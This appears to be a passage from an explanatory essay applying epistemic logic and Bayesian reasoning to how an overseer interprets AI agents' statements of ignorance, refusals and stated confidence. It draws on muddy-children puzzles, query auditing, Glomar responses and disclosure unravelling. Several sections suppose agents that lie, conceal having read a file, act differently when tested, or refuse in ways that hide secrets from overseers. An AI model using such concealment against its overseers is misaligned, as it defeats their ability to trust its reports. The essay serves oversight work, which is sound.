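*Knowing-Value Logic with Successor Arithmetic* (Wang, 2026) formalizes the puzzle and extends it to any number of rounds. If Anne and Bill take turns saying "I don't know", n times in total, and the next speaker says "I know", one of the numbers is n. "I don't know" means something different each time. Anne's first one means that her number isn't 0, while a second one, after Bill's, would mean that it isn't 0, 1 or 2. Suppose they said "I don't know" four times in total before Anne said she knew, but a summary kept only one from each of them. An overseer who relied on the summary would conclude that one of the numbers was 2, when it was really 4.

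### When "I don't know" stops teaching anything

If the numbers could be negative, every whole number would have two neighbours, so neither Anne nor Bill could know the other's number in any world. They would learn nothing from saying "I don't know", however many times they repeated it. In the original puzzle, 0 has only one neighbour, so the first "I don't know" rules out 0 as the speaker's number, and nobody has to make an opening announcement like the father's.

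Yamada (2026) proves in *Eventual and Strong Eventual Notions in Public Announcements* that an announcement changes nothing exactly when its content is already common belief, the counterpart of common knowledge in a logic where beliefs can be false. So a statement can teach people something even when everyone already knows it is true, as the father's statement did.

When there are finitely many possible worlds, each informative announcement eliminates at least one, so a series of ignorance statements can't keep being informative forever. Either somebody learns the answer, or the remaining ignorance becomes common knowledge and repeating it adds no information.

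A small change in what people hear at the start can determine which of these happens. Suppose the father had told the children, "Bob or Carol is muddy," instead of "At least one of you is muddy." For each remaining world, there would be another that differs only in whether Alice is muddy. Bob's and Carol's answers would be the same in both, so Alice would never find out.

### A remark about solvability

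Van Ditmarsch (2025) analyses a puzzle in which a very vague remark gets a stalled process moving. Gerhard Woeginger wrote it for a 2013 mathematical Advent calendar. Santa puts coloured hats on 126 gnomes without saying which colours he has used. Each gnome can see every hat except its own. Santa rings a bell every five minutes, and any gnome that has worked out the colour of its hat must leave at the next ring.

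As things stand, no gnome can ever leave, because it can always imagine that its own hat has some colour it hasn't seen. Everyone knows this. A gnome called Atto objects that the game would be impossible if, for example, every hat were a different colour. Santa answers that he chose the colours so that every gnome can work out its own.

His answer is enough, even though he has named no colour and given no number. If a gnome's colour appeared on no other hat, the gnome could never tell it from another colour it hadn't seen. Every gnome can work out its colour, so every colour must appear on at least two hats, and each gnome can already see all the colours in use.

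Van Ditmarsch works through a case with twelve gnomes, of whom two wear white hats, two wear black and eight wear rose. A gnome in white sees only one other white hat. That hat can't be the only one, so the gnome must be wearing white too. Both gnomes in white leave at the first ring, and so do both gnomes in black.

A gnome in rose sees two white hats, two black and seven rose, so it couldn't tell its colour at first. If it were wearing white, the other two gnomes in white would each have seen two white hats and stayed. They left, so it isn't wearing white, and by the same reasoning it isn't wearing black. All eight gnomes in rose therefore leave at the second ring.

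An outsider who sees no hats can also follow some of this. In Woeginger's full puzzle, ten gnomes leave at the first ring, so the outsider can infer that exactly five colours appear on two hats each.

Santa's remark is harder to formalize than the father's because it concerns what the gnomes will work out after hearing it. Taken too literally, it could describe almost any situation, since gnomes who somehow learned the exact arrangement of hats would all know their colours. Van Ditmarsch therefore looks for the largest set of arrangements that treats all colours alike and lets every gnome work out their own colour. For three gnomes and four possible colours, that set contains only the four arrangements in which all three hats match.

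People who set a task often tell the agent something like "you have everything you need to solve this". An overseer who leaves that sentence out of its model may think the agent's later "I know" is unfounded.

### Reading a transcript in order

An overseer should test each statement against the information available when the speaker made it. This means checking the statement only in the possible worlds that earlier statements have not ruled out.

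In Anne and Bill's conversation, Anne's "I don't know" seems to be a lie if the overseer tests it against what she knows at the end. If the overseer tests her later "I know" against what she knew at the beginning, it concludes that her number is 0, which she has already ruled out.

The tense of a remark also affects how much it reveals. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues note that their logic can't refer to the past, so they have to choose the moment at which to test Sum's "I knew you didn't". Once Product has said "I don't know the numbers", Sum knows that Product doesn't know them, whatever the numbers are. "I know you don't" would therefore have added no information, while "I knew you didn't" leaves only 145 of the 2,352 pairs. An overseer could lose most of the evidence by reading a paraphrase that changes "knew" to "know".

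An overseer should worry much more about the reverse order, in which an agent says "I know which key leaked" and later says "I don't know which key leaked". No truthful remark in between can explain the change, because ruling out possibilities never removes knowledge of a settled fact. Either one of the statements was false, or the agent has forgotten something.

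## What must an overseer assume before trusting the inference?

In every puzzle so far, the speakers told the truth and reasoned perfectly, and the listener knew exactly what each of them could see. An overseer of real agents can't take any of this for granted. The solutions rest on five assumptions:

- The overseer's list of possible worlds includes the real one.
- The overseer knows what each agent has observed.
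- Each speaker is sincere.
- Each speaker has drawn every conclusion that its evidence allows.
- All of this is common knowledge among everyone involved.

If even one of them fails, the overseer can end up certain of something false, and often nothing in the transcript will look wrong.

### A missing possibility

Announcements only remove worlds from the overseer's list, so a world missing at the start is never added. Suppose the company in the first example also had a backup key that the agent knew about and the overseer didn't. The alarm then means that at least one of three keys leaked. The agent reads that the payroll key is safe. The leak could still involve the mail key or the backup key, so the agent honestly says that it can't tell whether the mail key leaked. The overseer, which has only two keys on its list, wrongly concludes that the payroll key leaked.

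The overseer can sometimes detect an error of this kind. If the statements rule out every world on the list, at least one assumption must be false, although the overseer can't tell which. In the backup key example, two worlds remain, so the overseer gets no warning.

The agent's own list can be incomplete too. *Ignorance as an excuse, formally* (Kubyshkina, Pereira and Petrolo, 2025) separates people who have considered a proposition and can't decide from people who have never considered it. The usual definition of not knowing whether p requires at least one world where p is true and one where it is false. This doesn't fit somebody who has never heard of the novel *Midnight's Children*, because they aren't hesitating between worlds where Salman Rushdie wrote it and worlds where he didn't. The paper therefore allows incomplete worlds, in which a proposition can be neither true nor false.

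An agent could have read a clean payroll log without connecting it to the mail key. Its "I don't know" would then be honest, and the overseer would be wrong to infer that the payroll key leaked.

New information can turn one kind of ignorance into the other. In an example that Kubyshkina and colleagues take from the philosopher Peels, a parent gives a child some chocolate, with no reason to suspect that a stranger has poisoned it. A parent who has heard on the news that somebody is poisoning chocolate nearby would have that possibility in mind. An overseer's question can have the same effect as the news. Asking "Did the mail key leak?" may prompt the agent to think about the mail key for the first time, so it can be worth asking again later.

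### What the agent has seen

Suppose only Alice is muddy, but she has lost her glasses and can't see the other children's foreheads. She honestly says "I don't know" in the first round, and so do Bob and Carol. The overseer assumes Alice can see, so it rules out the world where only Alice is muddy, which is the real one.

The inference can also be wrong if an agent has seen more than the overseer thinks. Suppose Alice and Bob are both muddy, and Alice sees her reflection in a window. She says in the first round that she knows she is muddy. The overseer infers that she saw two clean foreheads, so it wrongly concludes that Bob is clean.

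The more evidence an agent has, the fewer the worlds in which it can truthfully say "I don't know" about a plain fact. If an overseer underestimates the evidence, it will rule out too few worlds after "I don't know", so its conclusions will be true but weaker than they could be. If it overestimates the evidence, it will rule out too many. The reverse holds for "I know". So when an overseer isn't sure what an agent has seen, it should read "I don't know" as if the agent had seen only what it certainly saw, and "I know" as if the agent had seen everything it might have seen.

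A cautious overseer who reads "I knew you didn't know" assumes that the speaker has as much evidence as possible and the listener as little as possible, because the statement is true in more worlds if the speaker has more evidence and in fewer if the listener does. The overseer who wrongly thought that Sum and Product knew of a limit of 100 assumed Product had more evidence than it did, and so ruled out pairs that were still possible.

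### Lies, bluffs and honest mistakes

Public announcement logic cannot model lies, because it deletes every world where the announced statement is false. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch, 2011) develops agent announcement logic to model them. In this logic, each announcement has a named speaker, and the logic describes belief instead of knowledge, since a successful lie produces a false belief. B_a p means that agent a believes p. When a says that p, there are three possibilities.

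| Announcement | What the speaker believes | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | p is true | B_a p |
| Lying | p is false | B_a ¬p |
| Bluffing | neither | ¬(B_a p ∨ B_a ¬p) |

This classification doesn't depend on whether p is true. A speaker who wrongly believes p and says so is being truthful and has made an honest mistake.

All three sound the same to a listener. In each case, a listener who believes the speaker rules out every world in which the speaker doesn't believe p. The speaker's own beliefs about p don't change. After a successful lie, the listener no longer considers the real world possible, so the logic has to keep the ruled-out worlds in the model and remove only the listener's links to them.

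Listeners who already believe that p is false can respond to being told p in different ways. A believing listener accepts p anyway and is left with no possible worlds, so its beliefs are inconsistent. A sceptical listener accepts only what it already considered possible. It keeps its view of the facts, but it can't tell from the words alone whether the speaker is mistaken, bluffing or lying. Van Ditmarsch also describes a third kind of listener, which ranks worlds by plausibility and gives up old beliefs in order to accept p.

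In this logic, agents always know what they believe, so an agent that says "I don't know" is either truthful or lying. It can't be bluffing, which would mean saying so without knowing whether it's true. Silence can also be a lie. In the muddy children puzzle, if everyone knows that children who know they are muddy should step forward, a child who knows she is muddy and doesn't step forward has lied.

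A single liar can mislead an overseer about every agent if the other agents believe the lie. Suppose only Alice is muddy. She sees two clean foreheads and knows the answer, but she says "I don't know" in both rounds. Bob sees mud on Alice and none on Carol. He believes Alice, so he rules out the world where only she is muddy and concludes that he must be muddy too. Carol reasons in the same way about herself. In the second round, Bob and Carol sincerely say that they know, and Alice says that she doesn't. The overseer finds only one world that fits these answers, in which Bob and Carol are muddy and Alice is clean, so it is wrong about all three children.

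Van Ditmarsch reworks the puzzle of the consecutive numbers in a similar way, with Anne holding 2 and Bill holding 3. Anne opens with the lie "I know your number." Only someone with 0 could truthfully say this at the start. Bill knows that Anne has 2 or 4, so he knows she is lying. Anne couldn't be sure that he would, because if he had held 1, he would have believed her and concluded that she had 0.

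Although the lie fails, it still gives Bill some information about Anne's number. If Anne had 4, she would know that Bill had 3 or 5 and that he wouldn't believe her. So if Bill is sceptical, he has some reason to think that she has 2.

In another version, Anne truthfully says that she doesn't know Bill's number, and then Bill lies and says that he knows hers. Anne believes him, mistakenly concludes that his number is 1, and says, "I know your number." Bill can then infer that she has 2, because with 4 she would have known he was lying. His claim to know her number was false when he made it, but it is now true. An overseer who trusted all three remarks would wrongly conclude that Bill had 0 or 1.

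Bill can tell that Anne lied in one version and made a mistake in the other, but only because the rules of the game are common knowledge. A listener whose own beliefs might be wrong can't reliably separate a lie from a mistake.

### Speakers who stop reasoning too soon

In the models in earlier sections, an agent knows everything that follows from what it has observed, a property logicians call logical omniscience. In *Introduction and Overview*, the opening chapter of their textbook, Fagin and colleagues say that we can't really hope to build logically omniscient robots. They treat knowledge as what a system's designer ascribes to an agent from outside, whether or not the agent could use it to answer a question. An agent can therefore know something in the model's sense and still honestly say "I don't know."

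Suppose the muddy children combine what they see with what their father said, but don't work out what the other children's answers imply. Alice and Bob are muddy and Carol is clean. In the first round all three say "I don't know", as before. In the second round Alice and Bob should each reason from the other's answer, but neither does, so all three say "I don't know" again.

| What the overseer has heard | Worlds left if the children reason perfectly | Worlds left if they look one step ahead |
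|---|---|---|
| The father's statement | 7 | 7 |
| "I don't know" from all three | 4 | 4 |
| "I don't know" from all three again | 1 | 4 |

An overseer who assumes perfect reasoning concludes that all three children are muddy, and is wrong about Carol. Children who reason only one step would have given the same second answer in all four remaining worlds, so that answer rules out none of them. An agent that made no deductions would have been just as misleading about the two keys.

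*Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* (Arthaud and Rinard, 2023) gives each agent a depth, the number of nested "knows" it can handle. "I don't know" has a depth of one, and processing it uses up one unit of the listener's depth. An agent that is too shallow for an announcement learns nothing from it. The one-step children have a depth of zero, which is enough for the father's statement about mud but not for a statement about what somebody knows.

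They prove that with k muddy children, a child can work out that she is muddy only if she has a depth of at least k − 1 and knows that she does. These conditions are sufficient if she also knows that a second muddy child knows he has a depth of at least k − 2, that the second child knows that a third knows their own depth is at least k − 3, and so on. With five muddy children, the required depths run from four down to zero.

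An overseer can be as cautious in its assumptions about an agent's reasoning as in those about the agent's evidence. When an agent says "I don't know" about a plain fact, it is safer to underestimate the agent's reasoning ability, because the overseer will then rule out too few possible worlds rather than too many.

### Doubts about doubts

The inference can fail even when all the speakers are honest, clever and well informed, because they aren't sure of this about each other. Fagin and colleagues imagine three muddy children, Alice, Bob and Charlie, who have all heard their father, but Alice thinks Bob may not be sure that Charlie did. That is enough to stop her answering "yes" to the third question, even if Bob knows that Charlie heard.

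An overseer who has assumed common knowledge can't make sense of Alice's third "I don't know", because no world on its list fits. If there were a fourth child, who was clean, and similar doubts led everybody to say "I don't know" in the third round, the overseer would find a world that fits and wrongly conclude that all four were muddy.

With k muddy children, Fagin and colleagues require everyone to know that everyone knows, through k − 1 levels, that the children can all see, hear, reason and tell the truth. If the father spoke to each child alone, and every child had secretly planted a microphone on all the others, his statement still wouldn't be common knowledge. Each child would know that all the others had heard it, but none of them would know that the others knew this.

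Limits on one agent's reasoning can make another agent uncertain in the same way. After each announcement, Arthaud and Rinard keep two copies of a world, one in which the announcement took place and one in which it didn't. Agents too shallow to follow the announcement can't tell the copies apart. If a deeper agent isn't sure whether a shallow one followed the announcement, it can no longer be certain of what the shallow one doesn't know.

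An overseer who asks one agent about one plain fact avoids most of these assumptions. The overseer must still be right about that agent's evidence, honesty and ability, but the agent doesn't have to know anything about the overseer or about other agents.

### From deletion to probability

An overseer will rarely be certain of all five assumptions. It can allow for this by estimating how likely the agent would be to make the statement in each possible world, rather than deleting the worlds in which the statement would be false. Deletion is the special case in which that likelihood is zero.

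Suppose an overseer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that an agent has read a confidential file. The overseer asks about the contents, and the agent says "I don't know." Agents that haven't read the file say this 95% of the time and otherwise guess. Candid agents that have read it say "I don't know" only 10% of the time, perhaps when they missed the relevant passage.

Out of 1,000 such agents, 200 have read the file and 800 haven't. Twenty of the readers and 760 of the others say "I don't know". Only 20 of the 780 agents that give this answer have read the file, so the probability that this agent has read it falls from 20% to about 2.6%.

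If readers conceal what they know and say "I don't know" 95% of the time, the probability stays at 20%. The words are the same in both cases, and only the readers' behaviour differs.

The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of the statement if the agent has read the file, divided by its probability if the agent hasn't. For candid readers it is 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11, and for concealing readers it is 1. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. Here the prior odds are 1 to 4, so the new odds are 1 to 38 if readers are candid.

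Usually the overseer won't know which kind of reader it is dealing with, and it has to average over both.

| Share of readers that conceal | Readers that say "I don't know" | Probability that the agent has read the file |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2.6% |
| A quarter | 31% | 7.6% |
| Half | 53% | 12.1% |
| All | 95% | 20% |

If agents that hide having read the file always said "I don't know", that answer would slightly raise the probability that an agent has read it, to 20.8%, because agents that haven't read it sometimes guess.

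Repeating the question helps less than it seems to. Suppose a quarter of readers always conceal, the rest never do, and an agent's two answers are otherwise independent. A second "I don't know" lowers the probability that the agent is a reader only from 7.6% to 6.1%, because most readers that answer this way twice are concealing. An overseer who applied the same likelihood ratio a second time would get 2.6%, which is far too low.

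The inference about the two keys also becomes less certain. Suppose the three worlds are equally likely, and the agent says "I can't tell" 95% of the time when it can't and 10% of the time when it could have worked out the answer. If the agent says "I can't tell", the probability that the payroll key leaked is then 95%.

Longer deductions are more likely to fail. With ten children, of whom five are muddy, the overseer hears forty statements of ignorance before anybody says "I know." If each statement has an independent 99% chance of being what a perfect and honest reasoner would say, the chance that all forty are right is only 67%.

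These calculations are only as accurate as the rates they use. An overseer can estimate the rates by questioning agents when it already knows which ones have read the file, as researchers have begun to do with language models. But an agent that recognises the test may behave differently outside it.

### When agents state how sure they are

"I don't know" can mean anything from a blind guess to near certainty. "I'm 60% sure" is more precise, but the overseer has to know how confident the agent was to begin with.

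Suppose the agent and the overseer both begin with a probability of 20% that somebody altered a file. The agent examines some evidence and says it is 60% sure that somebody did. Its odds have moved from 1:4 to 3:2, so its evidence must have had a likelihood ratio of 6. If the overseer has separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, it can combine the two and reach 75%. But if the agent had started from 50%, its evidence would have had a ratio of only 1.5, and the overseer should end up at 43%.

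The best-known theorem about people who compare probabilities also requires a shared starting point. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same priors (their probabilities before they saw any evidence), and their posteriors for some event (their probabilities afterwards) are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. This holds even if the two people saw completely different evidence.

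The theorem requires common knowledge. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) gives an example in which two people with the same prior disagree about a probability and both know that they disagree. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because their disagreement isn't common knowledge.

People can reach common knowledge by talking. *Rational dialogs* describes a Bayesian dialogue as one in which the speakers take turns stating their beliefs, each revising after hearing the other, until neither has anything new to say. Suppose somebody has broken into one of nine servers, each equally likely, and only servers 3 and 4 hold customer data. Agent A knows which rack the breached server is in (1–3, 4–6 or 7–9). Agent B knows which part of the network it is in (1–4, 5–8 or 9). All of this is common knowledge. The breached server is in fact number 1. The two agents take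 turns stating the probability that the breached server holds customer data, and an overseer listens.

| Statement | Servers still possible for the overseer |
|---|---|
| A: "One third" | 1 to 6 |
| B: "One half" | 1 to 4 |
| A: "One third" | 1 to 3 |
| B: "One third" | 1 to 3 |

A's first answer rules out the last rack, where A's probability would be zero. B's answer rules out servers 5 and 6 for the same reason. A then repeats "one third", which adds new information, like a repeated "I don't know". It rules out server 4, because A would now be certain if the server were in the middle rack. Server 4 had accounted for half of B's estimate, so that estimate falls to one third.

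Such an exchange always ends in agreement if each agent can distinguish only finitely many situations. According to *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), it takes fewer than n₁ + n₂ steps, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of situations the two agents can tell apart. In the server example, both numbers are 3, so the agents agree in fewer than 6 steps. The underlying result comes from *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982), which also shows that the agents can make progress while their stated probabilities stay the same. For any number n, there is a case in which both agents repeat the same conflicting probabilities for n − 1 steps and then suddenly agree.

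Agents can agree without having pooled what they know. Suppose two agents each see a different one of two fair coins, and the question is whether the coins match. Each says "50%" whatever it sees. They agree at once and have no reason to revise their estimates, although they could have settled the question by telling each other what they saw. An overseer learns nothing about the coins from their estimates.

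Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare, and that with probability 1 their process brings the agents in one step to the answer they would have reached by sharing their evidence directly. In the coin example, if the second coin lands heads 51% of the time, the agent that sees the first coin will say "51%" after heads and "49%" after tails, revealing what it saw. This only works if the agent gives exact figures, because saying "about half" in both cases would not reveal how the coin landed.

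Approximate agreement doesn't need a long conversation either. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* shows that two agents with a common prior can agree to within ε with high probability by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each of them knows. To agree to within ten percentage points, on the order of a hundred bits is enough. Aaronson also gives a procedure that agents with limited computing power can follow, using on the order of 1/ε² messages. Nobody who examined these agents' knowledge and the transcript could tell them from perfect Bayesians.

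The premises are demanding, and Aumann's statement of the theorem omits some of them. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) identifies four further assumptions in the proof. Two of these are that the agents have common knowledge of which prior they share, and common knowledge that each of them updates it by the standard rule of conditional probability.

An overseer that knows how many situations each agent can distinguish (n₁ and n₂) can use the theorem to work out how long an honest disagreement could last. If the agents still give different probabilities after n₁ + n₂ steps, at least one of the theorem's premises is false. They may have started from different priors or made mistakes in updating, or one of them may not be saying what it believes.

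## Can a refusal or a plea of ignorance give nothing away?

An agent can try to keep a secret without lying, by refusing to answer or by saying that it doesn't know. But either reply can give the secret away if the agent would have replied differently with nothing to hide. Database researchers have studied this problem in detail, because a program that guards confidential records can often only answer truthfully or refuse.

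### Denials that leak

A hospital may let medical researchers ask for totals and averages over its patients while keeping each patient's data private. But somebody could combine several individually harmless answers to work out one patient's data. A program called an auditor guards against this by refusing any question whose true answer, combined with the answers already given, would reveal a patient's data.

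*Denials leak information* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2013, first presented in 2005) showed that such refusals can reveal the values they are meant to protect. Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* illustrates this with an example of Nissim's. A database holds one number for each of three people. A user asks for the sum of the numbers, and the auditor answers 15. The user then asks for the largest, and the auditor refuses.

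The largest of three numbers that add up to 15 is at least 5. If it were 7, the auditor could safely have said so, because the user wouldn't know who had the 7 or how the other two people split the remaining 8. The same goes for any other maximum above 5. But if the maximum is 5, all three numbers must be 5. The auditor would refuse only in that case, so the user can work out all three numbers from its refusal.

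The refusal acts like a public announcement that rules out every possibility in which the auditor would have answered. If the numbers are non-negative integers, there are 136 ways to assign them to the three people so that they add up to 15. The refusal leaves only one, so it conveys about 7 bits of information if all 136 were equally likely.

In another of Nissim's examples, each number lies between 0 and 100, and the auditor must not let a user narrow any of them down to a range of one unit. The user asks for the sum of the first two numbers, and the auditor refuses. It refuses only if the sum is at most 1 or at least 199, so the user learns that the two numbers are either both between 0 and 1 or both between 99 and 100. The user then asks for the sum of the second and third numbers, and the auditor answers 50, which would be harmless without the earlier refusal. The second number can't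 be 99 or more, so the user now knows that the first two are between 0 and 1 and the third is between 49 and 50.

The auditor made this mistake because it tracked its answers but not its refusals. Kenthapadi's *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy* reports that an attacker could use some previously proposed auditors to compromise the privacy of a large fraction of the people in a database.

### Refusals the listener could have predicted

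The remedy is for the auditor to decide whether to refuse without looking at the confidential data. It may use only the earlier questions, the answers it gave and the new question. The user knows all of these too, so they could run the same procedure and predict every refusal. Kenthapadi and colleagues call this simulatable auditing.

A refusal is simulatable if the listener could have predicted it from what it already knew. The auditor would have refused in every world the listener still considers possible, so the refusal rules out none of them.

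This protection means refusing some questions that would have been safe to answer. When a user who knows that three numbers add up to 15 asks for the largest, a simulatable auditor can't check whether all three are 5. If they were, the answer would reveal them all, so the auditor has to refuse whatever the numbers are. In the version with whole numbers, it refuses in all 136 cases, although an answer would have exposed somebody in only one.

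Kenthapadi also considers a less absolute definition of privacy, under which an answer breaches privacy if it causes too large a change in the probability that somebody's value lies in some small range. An auditor can be simulatable under either definition.

The same reasoning applies to the agent that read the payroll key's log. Suppose it must keep the log's contents confidential, and the overseer asks whether the mail key leaked. Either honest answer, "yes" or "I can't tell", would reveal whether the payroll key leaked. Refusing only when the log is clean, or only when it shows a leak, would reveal just as much. The agent therefore has to refuse in both cases, even though nobody told it to keep the mail key's status secret.

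A refusal is simulatable, meaning that the listener could have predicted it, only if the listener already knows everything that went into the decision. If the agent refuses because someone privately warned it that the payroll log is sensitive, the overseer may learn from the refusal that there was a warning.

### Answering as if there were no secret

Controlled query evaluation concerns databases that answer logical questions, such as whether a particular supplier works on a particular project. A filter called a censor decides which true answers the user receives. *CQE in Description Logics Through Instance Indistinguishability (extended version)* (Cima, Lembo and colleagues, 2020) sets a strict condition for a safe censor. For every database that contains a secret, there must be one without any secrets for which the censor would give the same answers to every question.

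In their example, a company wants to hide that some of its suppliers work on both Project A and Project B. If a supplier works on both, the censor can answer every question as if that supplier worked only on B. The user can't tell this supplier from one that really works only on B.

A weaker condition requires only that the answers don't logically imply the secret. Suppose the database contains a single supplier, who works on both projects. The censor withholds every answer that links this supplier by name to Project A, but confirms that the supplier works on Project B and that somebody works on Project A. These answers meet the weaker condition, because the person on Project A could be somebody else. But if it were somebody else, the censor would have had no reason to withhold the name, so a user who knows how the censor works can infer the secret.

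An "or" question can cause a similar leak. *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* (Cima, Lembo and colleagues, 2024) examines a system that gives an answer only if every optimal censor would permit it. An optimal censor discloses as much as the rules allow. For the supplier on both projects, one optimal censor discloses Project A and another discloses Project B, so the system confirms neither project separately. But both censors permit it to confirm that the supplier works on A or B. If the supplier worked on only one project, the system would have named it, so the user can tell that the supplier works on both. The paper proves that the system satisfies the strict condition for simpler questions but not for "or" questions. A more cautious system, which uses only the facts that all the optimal censors disclose, satisfies it for both kinds of question.

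A censor can also hide secrets by lying, but it has to keep its lies consistent. Suppose a user asks whether at least one of two secrets is true, and the censor truthfully answers "yes". If it then denies each secret separately, the user knows it has lied. To avoid this, the censor has to lie about the combined question as well.

Some governments give answers of this kind. The US Freedom of Information Act lets agencies treat certain especially sensitive records as not subject to the law. According to a court decision cited by the Department of Justice, an agency then responds as if those records didn't exist. An agent that must never say anything false can't always do this, but it can refuse to answer both when there is a secret and when there isn't.

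### Neither confirm nor deny

In 1975 the journalist Harriet Ann Phillippi asked the CIA for records about the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the agency had built to salvage a sunken Soviet submarine. The CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny any involvement. People now call this a Glomar response.

An ordinary refusal wouldn't have been enough, because it confirms that the records exist. The US Office of Government Information Services, OGIS (2024), explains that an agency normally searches for the records, withholds what it must and cites the legal exemption it is using.

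Britain has similar rules, which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces. The ICO's *When to refuse to confirm or deny holding information* gives the example of a request to the education department for complaints made against Dominic Cummings, a former government adviser. Confirming that it held any would reveal that somebody had complained about him, and denying it would reveal that nobody had.

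An authority can refuse to confirm or deny that it holds information even when it holds none. A tribunal pointed out in 2012 that if authorities refused only when they held the information, refusing would amount to admitting they had it. Prosecutors give this response to every request about extradition proceedings until they have arrested the person. If they answered "no" when there were no proceedings, a refusal would tip people off that there were some.

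The ICO also tells authorities not to weigh the harm a document's contents might cause when they decide whether to confirm that it exists, because doing so could reveal that they have it. In 2016 a tribunal ruled against the Cabinet Office for making this mistake. The Cabinet Office had argued that disclosing what ministers discussed would be harmful, when the issue was whether revealing that they had discussed the subject at all would be. The rule has much the same effect as stopping an auditor from looking at the data.

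The wording of a question affects how much an authority has to refuse. A financial regulator can safely confirm that it received some complaints about banks in the last six months. But it may have to refuse to say whether it received any about one branch in the last month, since either answer could reveal something damaging.

### Can a person refuse consistently?

*Glomarization FAQ* (2023) applies the same idea to personal conversations. It recommends refusing to answer any question that has a possible answer that would be worth concealing if it were true, whether or not it is true.

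Imagine a suspect whose only crime was urinating in public with a bag over their head. The police ask about murder, bank robbery and drug dealing, and the suspect truthfully answers "no" each time. When they ask about the urination, the suspect refuses to answer, and the police know who did it. To keep the secret without lying, the suspect would have had to refuse to answer every question.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, doubts that anyone could live by this rule. In *Meta-Honesty*, he imagines that he spent last night hiding a fugitive marijuana seller from federal agents. If a friend asks what he was doing, his refusal to answer gives nothing away only if he also refuses after ordinary evenings. But almost any question about his life could have an answer he would want to hide, so he could hardly answer anything. He adds that the agents wouldn't know about his policy or be impressed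 by it.

Yudkowsky accepts that consistent refusal works for narrow subjects. A navy can refuse to say which submarines carry nuclear weapons, and a writer can refuse all questions about anonymous works. Listeners understand such policies, and the speaker can still talk normally about other things.

One reply is to make exceptions by weighing the gains and losses for every possible answer, whichever one is true. *Glomarization FAQ* describes somebody who has won a million-dollar lottery that Canadians can't enter. The winner would mildly prefer to keep their address private but must give it to collect the money. A Canadian would lose a little privacy by answering, while anybody else would lose a million dollars by refusing, so the winner should answer. Under police questioning, a guilty person loses much more by answering than an innocent person gains, so both should refuse.

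The FAQ also suggests refusing at random. Somebody who robs a bank on 1% of days, for example, could refuse to discuss 2% of their days, or 10% to be safer. This helps less than it might seem. Suppose they always refuse to discuss the days of robberies and make their other refusals at random. The table shows what a listener who knows this policy should conclude from a refusal.

| Share of days they refuse to discuss | Chance of a robbery, given a refusal |
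|---|---|
| 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 100% | 1% |

A refusal reveals nothing only in the last row, where they refuse every day. If they refuse on 10% of days, a refusal should still make the listener think a robbery is ten times as likely as before, and the listener can infer that they didn't rob a bank on any day they do discuss. But the listener may not be able to act on a 10% suspicion, in which case random refusals could still be useful.

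*Consistent Glomarization should be feasible* proposes adding "or I don't want to tell you" to every answer about one's life. Close friends could agree in advance that the phrase always applies, so nobody would have to say it. "I went to bed early, or I don't want to tell you" is true whatever the speaker did. This wording also avoids "or I did something I don't want to tell you about", which would incriminate the speaker if the friend found out they had stayed up.

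The friend still learns something from the choice of answer. Suppose the speaker has a secret on 1% of evenings, always covers it by saying "I went to bed early", and really does go to bed early on 20% of other evenings. In 1,000 evenings, the friend hears this answer 208 times, and the speaker has a secret on ten of those evenings. Hearing the answer therefore raises the probability of a secret from 1% to 4.8%. To avoid this, the speaker would have to give each cover story on secret evenings as often as it is true on ordinary ones. That would satisfy a probabilistic version of the strict condition for censors.

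Yudkowsky's own proposal allows a few lies but requires complete honesty about when the speaker would tell them. If he told a friend that he had stayed at home, the friend could rule out a trip to the cinema, because he wouldn't lie about that, but couldn't rule out that he was hiding a fugitive. An overseer could ask an agent when it would refuse or mislead. The answer would help the overseer estimate likelihood ratios if the agent described its own behaviour accurately. Yudkowsky warns that such questions shouldn't be used to discover the secret.

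### When silence counts as bad news

Consistent refusal is hard to maintain because speakers with nothing to hide would often rather answer. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed how this can make silence revealing. They considered sellers who know the quality of their goods and can either prove it or stay silent, but can't fake the proof.

Suppose an agent has a signed report that rates the security of its code from 1 to 5, with each score equally likely. The agent can show the report to the overseer or withhold it, but can't forge one. It wants the overseer's estimate of the score to be as high as possible, and the overseer knows this.

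If agents never showed their reports, the overseer would estimate a score of 3, the average. An agent with a 4 or a 5 would do better by showing its report. Once those agents show theirs, an agent that stays silent must have a 1, 2 or 3, so the overseer's estimate of its score falls to 2.

| Scores that agents still withhold | Estimate after silence | Who now prefers to show the report |
|---|---|---|
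| 1 to 5 | 3 | agents with a 4 or a 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | agents with a 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | agents with a 2 |
| 1 | 1 | nobody |

Economists call this unravelling. Every agent with a score above 1 ends up showing its report, and the overseer treats silence as proof of a 1. An overseer and an agent that both understand the situation can work out this result immediately, without going through the steps in sequence.

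The argument requires the overseer to know which way the agent would like to mislead it. Suppose half the agents want to seem as secure as possible and the other half want to seem insecure, perhaps to get a larger budget for repairs. If the overseer can't tell them apart, the first group can withhold scores of 1 or 2 and the second group scores of 4 or 5. The average withheld score is then 3, the same as the overseer's original estimate, so no agent that withholds its report would gain by showing it.

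Unravelling also explains why a policy of neither confirming nor denying needs firm rules. An authority that holds no relevant information may see no harm in saying so, but each time it does, its other refusals look more suspicious. The suspect caused the same problem by denying the murder and the bank robbery. An AI agent's developer could prevent this by requiring the agent to refuse all questions on a subject, even those it could answer harmlessly.

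### When the agent may really not know

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that a speaker can still withhold information if the listener isn't sure that the speaker has any. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agent has a security report, and that an agent without one can't prove it.

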